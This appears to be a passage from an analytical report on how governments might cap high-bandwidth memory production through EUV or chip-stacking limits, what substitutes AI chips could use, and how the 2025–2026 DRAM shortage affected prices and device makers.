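3D DRAM could greatly increase the number of bits that can be made under an EUV cap. If a conventional wafer needs six EUV passes, and a 3D wafer needs two and holds three times as many bits, the bits per pass would rise by a factor of 3 × 6 ÷ 2 = 9. These numbers are made up, since Micron has not disclosed how many layers or what density it is aiming for. It has two generations in development and no production date for either. Asianet Newsable's *Micron Says Rival DRAM Design Has ‘Fundamental Problems’* places 3D DRAM between two nodes that are still in early research, though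 DeBoer calls it a parallel path whose timing will depend on cost.

### What a blunt cap would stop, and when

A cap on deliveries of new EUV scanners would not immediately stop any HBM production. Samsung and SK hynix would keep the scanners they have, and Micron doesn't need EUV to make HBM4.

A complete ban on EUV exposures for DRAM would have a much larger effect. Samsung and SK hynix took about 82% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and their current products all use EUV. Roughly four-fifths of HBM production would therefore stop within months, once the wafers already past their EUV steps were finished. Micron could maintain its output and add to it by running more 1-beta wafers on lines meant for 1-gamma, up to the limit of its TSV capacity. SK hynix could return to HBM3 on 1z or try to redesign its HBM4 for DUV. Either would probably take a year or more, because it would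 have to install tools, prepare masks and have customers test the stacks again.

Governments would more likely set a quota than ban EUV in DRAM outright, and a quota might not reduce HBM output. Samsung and SK hynix have capacity for 300,000 to 400,000 HBM wafers a month. At about five EUV passes per wafer, they would need 18 million to 24 million passes a year. The 315 to 365 scanners expected at the end of 2026 can run 186 million to 216 million passes a year, so HBM needs about 8 to 13% of the total. If chipmakers gave HBM priority, they could make as many HBM wafers as before even with 20% fewer total passes. The cut would still affect accelerators if it reduced the supply of their logic chips.

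A quota would also affect the three makers unequally. If Micron's 1-gamma does need only one EUV layer, 60,000 EUV passes would be enough for 60,000 of its HBM4E wafers, but for only 10,000 SK hynix wafers with six EUV layers. The quota would then benefit whichever company had kept the most layers on DUV, and the others would move as many layers to DUV as they could.

A ban on EUV would affect more HBM by about 2028, because the newest HBM from all three large makers should depend on EUV by then. Micron could still return to its 1-beta process, which doesn't need EUV, if it had kept the masks and enough etching and deposition tools, but it would get up to about 23% fewer bits per wafer.

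## Whether stacking equipment can be told apart from equipment for other chips

An EUV cap would let some of the best HBM through while stopping a lot of ordinary memory. A stacking cap looks better by comparison, but it spares ordinary products only if the stacking tools make little besides HBM. Many of these tools have other uses, and manufacturers use similar machines to make camera sensors, flash memory, power chips and processors.

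### What else the tools make

Deep silicon etchers cut vias for several products besides HBM, including many image sensors. Sensor vias are usually wide for their depth, and the American control covers only etchers for holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, so it probably leaves out most of the etchers that sensor makers need. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that BIS wanted to keep allowing sales of TSV tools that make older kinds of chip.

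The same threshold can't separate HBM from silicon interposers, because the vias in both have about the same ratio of depth to width. An interposer is typically about 100 micrometres thick, with vias about 10 micrometres wide, while an HBM die has vias roughly 50 micrometres deep and 5 micrometres wide. BIS seems to accept that these etchers have other legitimate uses, since it reviews licence applications for them case by case where none of its other restrictions apply.

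Interposers are less of a problem than this suggests, because most large ones go under AI accelerators, which a government capping HBM wants to limit anyway. Saroha (2026), an analyst at the market-research firm Yole Group, also expects interposers made from resin or thin wiring layers to take market share from silicon ones.

Stacked processors also need vias, but their production volumes are small so far. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) cites TrendForce estimates that TSMC's capacity for stacked logic was a few thousand wafers a month in 2024 and roughly doubles each year. If "a few thousand" means 3,000 to 5,000, the 2026 figure is 12,000 to 20,000, or 2 to 5% of HBM capacity, which is 400,000 to 500,000 wafers a month.

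Flash memory could add much more use of TSV etchers outside HBM. According to The Korea Times' *Samsung showcases chip 3D architecture strategy at SEMICON Taiwan* (2026), Samsung plans to join four or eight flash dies with TSVs in zNAND-O and expects to send out samples in 2028. Samsung intends it for storing large AI models, so a government might not mind restricting it. But if the design spread to ordinary storage, TSV etchers would be a much less reliable sign of HBM production.

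The thinning tools are far less specific to HBM. Manufacturers grind nearly every chip thinner before packaging it. Flash makers thin dies to tens of micrometres so that eight or sixteen fit in one package, and makers of power chips thin their wafers to reduce electrical resistance. The thinnest power wafers also need temporary carriers, as HBM wafers do. Copper plating is just as widespread, because advanced logic chips have copper wiring.

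Thermocompression bonders can only partly be told apart from equipment for other chips. TrendForce relays an estimate that Hanmi had 90% of the market for the bonders used on HBM3E. Machines built to stack thin DRAM dies have few buyers outside HBM, but other thermocompression bonders have many. In July 2026, ASMPT announced orders for more than 50 that attach logic chips to package substrates. That is about as many as SK hynix was using for all its HBM4 in December 2025, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025). Hanmi has also begun selling bonders that place GPUs, CPUs and HBM on an interposer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026).

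Inspectors could tell HBM bonders from logic bonders, since logic bonders handle larger dies and don't have to build a tall stack. It is less clear how much work it would take to convert a logic bonder to HBM.

The table ranks the tools from most to least specific to HBM. The order is based on judgement, because toolmakers publish few sales figures broken down by use.

| Tool | Main other uses | How specific to HBM |
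|---|---|---|
| Thermocompression bonders for DRAM stacks | Stacked server memory | High |
| Deep via etchers and reveal etchers | Interposers, stacked processors, server memory | Fairly high by volume |
| Hybrid bonders that place single dies | Stacked processors | Low, but likely to rise |
| Temporary bonders | Power chips and other thin wafers | Low |
| Hybrid bonders that join whole wafers | Image sensors, flash memory | Very low |
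| Grinders, plating and deposition tools | Nearly all chips | Very low |

A register could reasonably cover the first two rows and ignore the grinders, because a maker can't build an HBM stack with grinders alone.

### Server modules built from stacked DDR5

The hardest case is the high-capacity server module. It holds ordinary DDR5, but its makers stack the dies with TSVs, and a stacking cap would identify HBM by that same step. They stack the dies this way because each die connected directly to the module's data wires slows data transfer. In a TSV stack, only the bottom die connects to those wires, and it passes data to the dies above.

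According to Kingston's *32Gbit DRAM*, makers once needed TSVs for any DDR5 server module of 128 gigabytes or more. Modules of 128 gigabytes stopped needing them when a single die reached 32 gigabits, or 4 gigabytes. Forty such dies hold 160 gigabytes, which leaves 128 for data after a fifth goes to error correction.

Single dies also have advantages over stacks. When Micron introduced its 128-gigabyte module, it claimed up to 24% better energy efficiency than competitors' TSV-stacked products, according to AnandTech's *Micron Introduces 128 GB DDR5-8000 RDIMMs with Monolithic 32 Gb Die*. Micron has also advertised a 96-gigabyte module as costing half as much as a 128-gigabyte stacked one. These comparisons come from a seller, but they suggest that makers avoid TSVs in ordinary memory when they can.

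TSVs are still useful at 256 gigabytes. Micron's newest module of that size uses them to stack its dies and can use over 40% less power than two 128-gigabyte modules, according to I-Connect007's *Micron Redefines AI Performance With Sampling of 256GB DDR5 Server Module*. Tom's Hardware's *Micron shows massive 256GB DDR5-8800 memory sticks* describes a Micron module that reaches the same capacity without TSVs by putting 80 single-die chips on a taller board. The taller board doesn't suit the thinnest servers. A 64-gigabit die would allow 256 gigabytes on forty chips, so the capacity at which TSVs are needed may rise again, to 512 gigabytes.

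Memory makers do not publish how many server modules use TSVs, but a rough calculation shows how much they could matter. Suppose makers sold a million 256-gigabyte modules a year. At the density of the LPDDR5X die that Choe measured, a 32-gigabit die covers about 73 square millimetres, and nearly 900 fit on a wafer. If 85% work:

760 good dies ÷ 80 per module = 9.5 modules per wafer.

1,000,000 ÷ 9.5 ÷ 12 = about 8,800 wafers a month.

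That is around 2% of HBM capacity. A government could count these wafers towards the limit, which would reduce HBM output only slightly and give makers another reason to use single dies. Exempting them would be riskier, because a maker could declare wafers as server memory and make HBM4 from them. At 30 stacks per wafer, 8,800 wafers a month would supply enough HBM4 for 33,000 eight-stack accelerators a month. Inspectors would have to check the via masks to rule this out. That check should be reliable, because a server die needs far fewer vias than an HBM die.

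### How fast a maker could add hidden capacity

Bonders are cheap and arrive quickly. On 8 June 2026, Hanmi announced a bonder order from SK hynix worth 44.2 billion won, or about $33 million. *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order* (Hong, 2026) puts the order at about 15 machines, for delivery by 2 September, less than three months later. A bonder fits on a truck, while an EUV scanner costs as much as 130 to 180 of these bonders and takes many months just to rebuild at the customer's site.

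SK hynix's expansion plans give an idea of what 15 bonders can do. In December 2025, TrendForce relayed an expectation that the company would order about 100 bonders as it expanded its M15X factory. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026) gives the factory's planned output as 40,000 wafers a month at first and 80,000 in 2027. If all of these became HBM4 on those 100 machines, each bonder would handle 400 to 800 wafers a month:

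15 bonders × 400 to 800 wafers = 6,000 to 12,000 wafers a month.

6,000 to 12,000 × 30 stacks ÷ 8 = about 22,000 to 45,000 accelerators a month.

SK hynix may use more or fewer machines than the press expected, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Still, an undeclared purchase of this size would exceed a limit of 300,000 wafers by 2 to 4%.

Tracing every bonder would also be difficult because there are so many. ASMPT alone reports more than 500 installed thermocompression tools. Hanmi could build 264 a year in 2024 and planned to reach 420 in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'HBM Boom' Equipment Sales Surge* (2024). At 400 wafers per bonder, one year of that output could equip about a third of the world's current HBM capacity.

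The number of suppliers is growing too. ASMPT's bonders did not work at first for SK hynix's twelve-high HBM3E. They later helped the company mass-produce it, according to an SK hynix statement that TrendForce relayed in December 2025. By then ASMPT had supplied about half the bonders SK hynix was using for HBM4. Samsung's toolmaking subsidiary, SEMES, is developing hybrid bonders. A sale by a subsidiary to its parent chipmaker would be easier to leave out of a register than a sale by an outside company.

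Buying a bonder does not immediately give a maker more HBM. SK hynix ordered bonders from Hanwha in March 2025 but still wasn't using any of Hanwha's machines that December. Newcomers have a harder time because they must also make DRAM with working vias. Outside packaging companies can do only part of the job, as SJSemi does for Huawei. They can thin, bond and test wafers, but DRAM makers normally cut the vias partway through the DRAM process, before they finish the wiring. A hidden packaging line would therefore need unreported wafers from a DRAM factory.

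### What hybrid bonding would do to a register

Hybrid bonding, which joins dies without bumps, needs them to be extremely flat and clean. According to Tom's Hardware, the insulating surface around the copper pads can vary by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, and the pads sit a few nanometres lower so that they expand into contact at 200 to 300 °C. A particle smaller than a micrometre can leave a gap across many pads.

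Logic makers already use hybrid bonding in volume. AMD uses it to add cache memory to processors, and Intel uses it in its Clearwater Forest server chip. Flash makers bond whole wafers this way, according to Yole Group's *Advanced packaging is the engine driving back‑end equipment growth*, and so do makers of image sensors.

A register could safely leave out the machines that join whole wafers. They bond every die, including the bad ones, and too many HBM dies are bad for that to work. If 70% of the dies on each wafer work, only 0.7^12 = 1.4% of twelve-die stacks would have no bad dies. HBM makers need machines that pick out tested dies and place them one at a time, and AMD's and Intel's stacked processors are made with the same kind of machine. Applied Materials' *Hybrid Bonding at Scale* markets a single such system for AI, computing and memory.

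If HBM makers switched, a register of thermocompression bonders would gradually stop describing HBM capacity. The replacement register would be shorter, but it would include tools for ordinary processors. Each machine would also matter more. The Applied Materials system has a rated speed of about 1,600 placements an hour. With twelve placements per stack and 90% running time:

1,600 ÷ 12 × 0.9 × 730 hours = about 88,000 stacks a month.

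By the earlier estimate, a thermocompression bonder handles 12,000 to 24,000. A hybrid bonder may run well below its rated speed when stacking HBM, but one hidden hybrid bonder could plausibly replace several of today's machines.

The switch keeps moving later. HBM4 kept its bumps because JEDEC raised the maximum height of a stack from 720 to 775 micrometres, which left room for them even in sixteen-high stacks. The companies now differ on what comes next:

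- Samsung has sent customers hybrid-bonded HBM4 samples and wants to use the method in part of its HBM4E. It plans to test whether it can mass-produce these stacks through 2027, according to Seo, in *삼성전자, 온양 가동 1년 앞당겼다…HBM '적층 전쟁'*, a Korean news report.
- SK hynix does not expect the method to be ready for HBM4E. One of its packaging executives said so in August 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026) reports, which makes HBM5 the earliest date. Seo cites a Counterpoint forecast that SK hynix will introduce HBM5 in 2029 or 2030 and expand hybrid bonding with it.

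Hybrid bonding may not arrive even with HBM5. *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) reports that cost and process-control problems threaten that date. JEDEC is also discussing stacks of 900 to 1,000 micrometres, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026), and taller stacks would make it easier to keep the bumps. Hanmi says its present type of bonder will do for HBM5, according to TrendForce's *Hanmi Reportedly Eyes Hybrid Bonders by 2027* (2025), though the company has an obvious interest in saying so. A register built in 2027 would probably stay useful for SK hynix until about 2029, but it might start to miss some of Samsung's production a year or more earlier.

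### Counting wafers at the factories

Advocates of a stacking cap can answer much of this by proposing that inspectors count TSV wafers and finished stacks at the three large makers' sites instead of tracing every tool. It would then not matter whether a grinder also thins power chips or whether a stack comes from a bumped or a hybrid process.

Inspectors would also have to count wafers at DRAM factories that declare no HBM. SK hynix processes about 550,000 DRAM wafers a month, according to TrendForce. If it diverted 10,000 wafers to a secret packaging site, its total would fall by only 1.8%, which it could explain as scrap. But a factory that makes no TSV products has no reason to own a deep via etcher or a mask for vias, and inspectors could check for both in a visit. A packager could try to cut the vias later, from the back of a finished wafer, as sensor makers sometimes do. The DRAM design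 would still need empty space for thousands of vias, and that space would show in the other masks.

This works much less well for companies outside the agreement. Without Chinese consent, nobody could count wafers at CXMT or at Huawei's suppliers. Governments would have to trace chipmaking tools instead, and their record at that is poor. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the flash maker YMTC had deceived exporters by using shell companies to buy American equipment. A toolmaker's delivery records could therefore be complete but name the wrong owner for some machines.

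## Whether AI chips can do without HBM

A limit on HBM slows AI only if other memory is a poor replacement. Chip designers have several alternatives, some of which were already on sale in late 2026. Their suitability depends on the task, because a language model uses memory very differently when it processes a prompt than when it generates an answer.

### Why bandwidth limits the generation of text

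A model can process a whole prompt at once, but it generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights and the stored context again for each token. Each fetched weight is used for only one multiplication and one addition per user. If a weight takes up one byte, the chip does two operations per user for each byte of weights it fetches.

AI processors are designed to perform many operations for each byte they read from or write to memory. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research group, models a chip that can perform 2,250 trillion operations and move 4 terabytes of data to and from memory each second. It needs about 562 operations per byte to stay busy. Serving many users with each reading of the weights raises the ratio, but only to a limited extent, because the chip must still read each user's context separately.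 For Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, the study calculates about 42 operations per byte with 32 users, which would use only 7% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

When a model reads a 1,500-token prompt, by contrast, the processor uses each weight 1,500 times per fetch, or about 3,000 operations per byte, so arithmetic becomes the limit. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) likens training to prompt reading, because both process whole sequences at once. But training now includes a lot of generation, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts for another program to score. Patel and colleagues call reinforcement learning the main driver of AI progress.

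### HBM4 and DDR5 along the same chip edge

Patel compares an HBM4 stack, which delivers 2.5 terabytes a second, with DDR5 along the same 11 to 13 millimetres of chip edge. DDR5 has room there for 64 or at most 128 data wires, each carrying up to 8 billion transfers a second, so it delivers at most 128 gigabytes a second, a twentieth as much as HBM4. However, a DDR5 wafer holds three to four times as many bits as an HBM wafer.

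Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* gives the combined bandwidth of Rubin's eight HBM4 stacks as 19.2 terabytes a second, after Nvidia lowered its specification. DDR5 along the same edge would give 8 × 128 = 1,024 gigabytes a second. Suppose a model has 140 gigabytes of weights and each user has 4 gigabytes of context. For one user, the ceilings are:

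HBM4: 19,200 ÷ (140 + 4) = 133 tokens a second.

DDR5: 1,024 ÷ (140 + 4) = 7 tokens a second.

With 32 users, each step reads 140 + 32 × 4 = 268 gigabytes:

| Tokens a second | HBM4 | DDR5 |
|---|---|---|
| One user alone | 133 | 7 |
| Each of 32 users | 72 | 4 |
| All 32 users together | 2,290 | 122 |

The DDR5 chip could have far more memory and so serve more users at once, but reading their contexts would take up nearly all its bandwidth. Its total output could never exceed 1,024 ÷ 4 = 256 tokens a second. Patel therefore considers bandwidth per wafer more important than bits per wafer. By the earlier estimates, an HBM4 wafer gives 30 stacks, or 77 terabytes a second. A DDR5 wafer with 760 good dies at 6.4 gigabytes a second each gives about 5 terabytes a second.

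AI agents that work unattended for hours might not need fast memory. Patel disagrees, saying that Anthropic could already sell a version of its Opus 4.6 model at half the speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, but doesn't because nobody wants a slow model. This is decent evidence about what customers want when fast service is available, but under a strict cap some would have to choose between a slow model and no model.

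### GDDR7 and LPDDR5X

The table gives an example of each alternative.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Best suited to | EUV | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 | 1.8 TB/s (RTX 5090 graphics card) | Reading prompts, perhaps some training | On newer nodes of all three makers | On sale |
| LPDDR5X | 0.12 TB/s (Apple M4) | Slow generation | On newer nodes of all three makers | On sale |
| On-chip SRAM | 150 TB/s (Groq 3) | Fast generation | Yes, for the processor | Nvidia planned shipments from the third quarter |
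| High-bandwidth flash | 0.4 to 3 TB/s (one stack) | Holding weights during generation | Not for the flash dies | Samples due in 2027 |
| Bonded DRAM | 30 TB/s (modelled chip) | Generation | Depends on the node | Mostly research |

GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards, is the strongest ordinary alternative to HBM. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of processors to estimate that each millimetre of chip edge provides 8 gigabytes a second of bandwidth with LPDDR5X, 22 with GDDR7 and 68 with HBM3.

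They then simulated an AI chip with 64 gigabytes of GDDR7 at about 2 terabytes a second. It processed prompts 8% faster than a simulated Nvidia H100, which uses HBM3, and generated text at 80% of the H100's speed. Its processor and memory together cost 52% less than the H100's if HBM costs three times as much per gigabyte as GDDR7.

That result is impressive, but the H100 dates from 2022. Rubin has more than nine times the bandwidth of the simulated GDDR7 chip, so matching one Rubin's text output could take about nine of the GDDR7 chips. Each would need a processor die almost as large as a scanner can print. A limit on HBM would then increase demand for logic wafers.

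Memory wafers would be less of a problem. Assuming a GDDR7 die measures 60 square millimetres and 85% of dies work, a wafer yields about 930 working dies. At 128 gigabytes a second each, they provide 119 terabytes a second, more than the dies from an HBM4 wafer. The GDDR7 wafer would stay ahead for any die smaller than about 90 square millimetres. But GDDR7 needs too much room along the processor's edge. At 22 gigabytes a second per millimetre, the simulated chip would use 93 millimetres of edge for memory, out of roughly 112 if it is square. Training also needs fast links to other chips, and these compete for the same edge.

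Nvidia announced a GDDR7 chip of its own, Rubin CPX, in September 2025 to process long prompts, but the chip was missing from its March 2026 roadmap, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). Nvidia's Ian Buck said the company had withdrawn it to concentrate on generating text and still considered it a good idea, in an interview transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026). The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo now expects CPX in early 2027 with 288 gigabytes of HBM4 instead of 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, according to Schilling's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7*. If he is right, Nvidia has chosen HBM even for processing long prompts, the job for which GDDR7 looked most suitable.

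LPDDR5X, the memory used in phones, is a weaker substitute. The largest printable die, 26 by 33 millimetres, has 118 millimetres of edge. If LPDDR5X connections filled that edge, the chip would get only about 0.94 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. LPDDR suits very large models whose users can accept slower responses. In October 2025, Qualcomm announced an inference card of this kind, the AI200, with 768 gigabytes of LPDDR. Nvidia also uses LPDDR for the Vera processors that run ordinary software next to its GPUs.

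### Large on-chip SRAM

SRAM stores bits in transistors on the processor itself, so its bandwidth does not depend on the length of the chip's edge, but it takes up far more area per bit than DRAM. The Groq 3, which Nvidia developed after a $20 billion deal with the startup Groq, has 512 megabytes of SRAM and reads it at 150 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (2026). A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fill about 1,950 of these chips but would fit on four Rubins.

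Nvidia therefore combines the two. Buck explains that the Groq chips hold the weights while Rubin GPUs keep each user's context in HBM. In the earlier example, moving the weights out would leave room for 72 users' contexts in Rubin's 288 gigabytes:

19,200 ÷ 288 × 72 = 4,800 tokens a second.

That is about twice as many as before, so SRAM could double the text that chips generate with a fixed supply of HBM. Nvidia claims 35 times the throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models, but it compares the combined system with the older Blackwell generation.

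SRAM without any DRAM looks much worse. Ma and Patterson report that Groq and Cerebras, another maker of SRAM-based chips, both had to add external DRAM as models grew. In Davies and colleagues' model of Llama 3 70B, SRAM-only systems cost nearly ten times as much per token at modest speeds and cannot serve contexts of 128,000 tokens. Training needs even more memory per weight, so SRAM alone is a poor fit for it too.

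A stacking cap or stack control would not affect these chips, but a blunt cap on EUV would. Samsung makes the Groq 3 on a 4-nanometre process that uses EUV.

### High-bandwidth flash and bonded DRAM

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) stacks storage memory the way HBM stacks DRAM. SK hynix and SanDisk published the first specifications in August 2026, with up to 512 gigabytes and 3 terabytes a second per stack, according to *SK Hynix, Sandisk release first HBF specs* (Wang, 2026). SanDisk finished designing its first die in October and expects to ship samples in 2027, according to ServerNews' *SanDisk сделала ставку на HBF, но выпускать её пока негде*.

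Flash is slow to write and wears out. *SlipStream* (2026) puts flash's write bandwidth at 100 to 1,000 times lower than HBM's and so uses flash only for weights, which do not change while a model answers questions. Flash could not hold the weights during training, when they change constantly. Ma and Patterson add that reading from flash takes microseconds, far longer than reading from DRAM, and conclude that systems will still need DRAM. But like SRAM, flash could make the remaining HBM more productive. In the simulations of *FlashAccel* (2026), adding six flash stacks to a GPU with HBM multiplied its throughput by 2.49.

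Flash makers print their memory dies without EUV, so a cap on EUV scanners would have little effect on HBF, except perhaps through its base dies. The American definition of HBM covers DRAM and probably leaves flash out. A stacking cap could include HBF more easily, because HBF stacks, like HBM stacks, need through-silicon vias.

Bonded DRAM connects to the processor across the chip's whole face instead of along its edge. Davies and colleagues model a version with 30 terabytes a second of bandwidth but only 36 gigabytes of capacity, compared with 18 terabytes a second and 192 gigabytes for their HBM4 chip. Heat is also a problem. One design in *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) stayed just below the memory's 85 °C limit only after 30% of its arithmetic capacity was removed. Losing that capacity matters less for generating text, which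 leaves most arithmetic units idle, than for training or reading prompts. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) therefore proposes separate chips for prompts and generation, both with bonded DRAM.

Most of this work is still research, but Tom's Hardware reports that Micron plans a product called vertical HBM on its upcoming 1-delta node. Micron will also use that node for DDR, LPDDR and graphics memory. A control on finished stacks could miss bonded DRAM, because a maker that builds the memory directly onto the processor never has a separate stack to count. A cap on stacking could still cover the TSVs and hybrid bonding.

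### How much performance an HBM limit would cost

Patel and colleagues argue that designs using other memory perform worse, and note that all leading AI accelerators use HBM. Zhang and colleagues disagree that other memory is worse for reading prompts, but they still choose HBM for the chip that generates output. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how much of the work is reading prompts.

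No sound estimate seems to exist for a whole industry under an HBM limit, but Zhang and colleagues' simulated data centres allow a rough one for serving users. They assigned prompt reading to GDDR7 chips and generation to HBM chips, then counted how many eight-chip machines they needed for the same service. For a coding assistant, 7 HBM machines and 18 GDDR7 machines could replace 25 HBM machines. For a chatbot, 17 HBM machines and 8 GDDR7 machines could replace 23 HBM machines. In a third case, reported by Davies and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek uses ten times as many machines for generation as for prompts.

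The last column shows what would happen if governments halved the HBM supply and GDDR7 chips were plentiful.

| Workload | HBM saved by using GDDR7 for prompts | Output after halving HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | 72% | 100% |
| Chatbot | 26% | 68% |
| DeepSeek's ratio | 9% | 55% |

Halving HBM would thus reduce output by between 0 and 45%. The lower end is probably out of date, because the typical request to the simulated coding assistant had 1,500 tokens of input and only 13 of output, while current reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer. A loss of 30 to 45% seems more plausible for reasoning models, before any gain from SRAM or flash. The loss would be closer to 50% at first, because new chips take years to design. None of these simulations tested training, so the estimate is of little use there.

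Designers can also reduce the effect of a limit on HBM by putting less of it on each chip. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia is testing versions of its next chip with much less HBM because of the shortage. *黃仁勳藉一場大缺貨改寫比賽規則 記憶體廠紅利沒預期那麼高了* (KP) reports that the smallest version has 192 gigabytes instead of a terabyte, so the same memory would supply about five times as many chips. Each chip would have less room for long contexts, but 576 of them linked together would still share more than 100 terabytes. If Nvidia saves memory by using shorter stacks, each chip could also keep most of its bandwidth.

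### AI demand for phone and PC memory

If AI companies successfully switched away from HBM, they would buy the kinds of memory that phones and PCs use. This has already begun with GDDR7. According to TrendForce's outlook for the fourth quarter of 2026, reported in udn's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*, AI chips are the main driver of GDDR7 demand. Memory makers can't produce much of it because they are using their advanced capacity for server memory, and some PC brands are considering a return to the older GDDR6. Phone makers' memory allocations also remain tight, even though they are building fewer phones.

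LPDDR accelerators could add a lot to this demand. At Patel's figure of 12 gigabytes per iPhone, one card with 768 gigabytes uses as much LPDDR as 64 iPhones, so a million cards would use as much as 64 million.

The number of wafers AI companies would need to replace HBM with LPDDR depends on whether they have to match its capacity or its bandwidth. LPDDR gets three times as many bits from a wafer, so it could match HBM's capacity with a third of the wafers. A wafer of the LPDDR5X dies that Choe measured gives about 1,540 good dies at 85% yield. At 17 gigabytes a second each, those dies provide 26 terabytes a second, a third of what an HBM4 wafer provides, so matching HBM's bandwidth would take three times as many wafers. A stacking cap would free wafers for phones and PCs, but AI companies could end up buying LPDDR made from those wafers.

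## What the shortage of 2025 and 2026 shows about memory prices

Cloud companies were already competing with phone and PC makers for ordinary memory in 2026, and by the third quarter DRAM cost more than four times as much as a year earlier. No EUV cap was in force apart from the ban on exports to China, but the shortage is still the best available evidence of what happens when demand for ordinary memory exceeds a supply that can't grow quickly.

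### Prices and revenue by quarter

DRAM makers sell most of their output under contracts, and large buyers usually renegotiate the prices every quarter. TrendForce tracks these prices and the industry's revenue. The figures below come from TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) and from Evertiq's reports on TrendForce data, including *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) and *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

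| Quarter | DRAM revenue, with HBM | Change in revenue | Change in contract prices, without HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | +31% | — |
| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | +29% | +45 to 50% |
| Q1 2026 | $97.0 billion | +81% | +90 to 95% (forecast) |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | +60% | — |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | +24% | +13 to 18% (estimate) |
| Q4 2026 | — | — | +10 to 15% (forecast) |

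In a shortage, contract prices rise faster than the average prices makers receive. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the average selling price rose by about 40% at Samsung, around 25% at SK hynix and 17% at Micron, all less than the rise in contract prices shown in the table. SK hynix sells more HBM, whose price moves less, and Micron had settled its contracts earlier.

Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.65 times its level a year before. Counterpoint's separate count shows a rise of 369%, to 4.69 times, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Counterpoint also found that shipments, measured in bits, rose only about 4%. If both figures cover the same year, the average price rose to:

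4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.5 times its earlier level.

News reports differ on whether the 4% is growth over a year or over one quarter. TecnoAndroid's *CXMT scende al 9% nelle DRAM, Samsung accelera sulla produzione* gives a year, but IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026) gives a quarter. If it is one quarter, shipments probably grew more than 4% over the year. TrendForce's reports describe small changes in late 2025 and modest growth in the second quarter of 2026, so 15% for the whole year would be a generous guess. With 15% growth, the average price would have risen to 4.1 times its earlier level.

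The price of ordinary DRAM rose more than the average. TechRadar cites contract prices for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip of $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, 5.5 times as much.

### Who went without

Data centres took a larger share of memory and nearly everyone else got less. The Korea Times (2026) reports a Counterpoint forecast that the memory market, including flash, would reach 4.2 times its 2025 revenue in 2026, and that the share from servers would rise from 37% to 56%. Spending would then grow as follows:

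Servers: 4.2 × 56 ÷ 37 = 6.4 times.

Everyone else: 4.2 × 44 ÷ 63 = 2.9 times.

If total bits grew by 10% and prices rose equally for data centres and other buyers, the average price would be 3.8 times its 2025 level. The other buyers would spend nearly three times as much as in 2025 and get about 23% fewer bits.

That is close to what happened to devices. TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments fell about 20%. In the same quarter, Samsung made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion), while its phone and network division lost money.

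In March 2026, Dylan Patel used the iPhone to explain the cost to phone buyers. The price of its DRAM had risen from $3–4 a gigabyte to about $12, so the 12 gigabytes in each phone went from $36–48 to about $144. That is an increase of roughly $100, not counting more expensive flash storage. Prices have since risen further. At Counterpoint's third-quarter average of $1.90 a gigabit, or $15.20 a gigabyte, the same 12 gigabytes would cost about $182.

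Patel expected the damage to fall mostly on cheap phones. Memory makes up more of their cost, and their makers have thinner margins and rarely sign long contracts for memory. His analysts in Asia saw Xiaomi and Oppo cutting their low-end and mid-range volumes by half. He forecast that phone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026, then to 500 or 600 million in 2027.

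Patel's forecast for 2026 implies a fall of 27%. A 20% fall from the same starting point would leave 880 million phones, so he was right about the direction but probably somewhat too pessimistic. The comparison is rough because the 20% figure covers phones and PCs together, and full-year counts won't be available until 2027. His forecast for 2027 would require a further fall of 32 to 43% from 880 million, which seems unlikely if memory prices level off.

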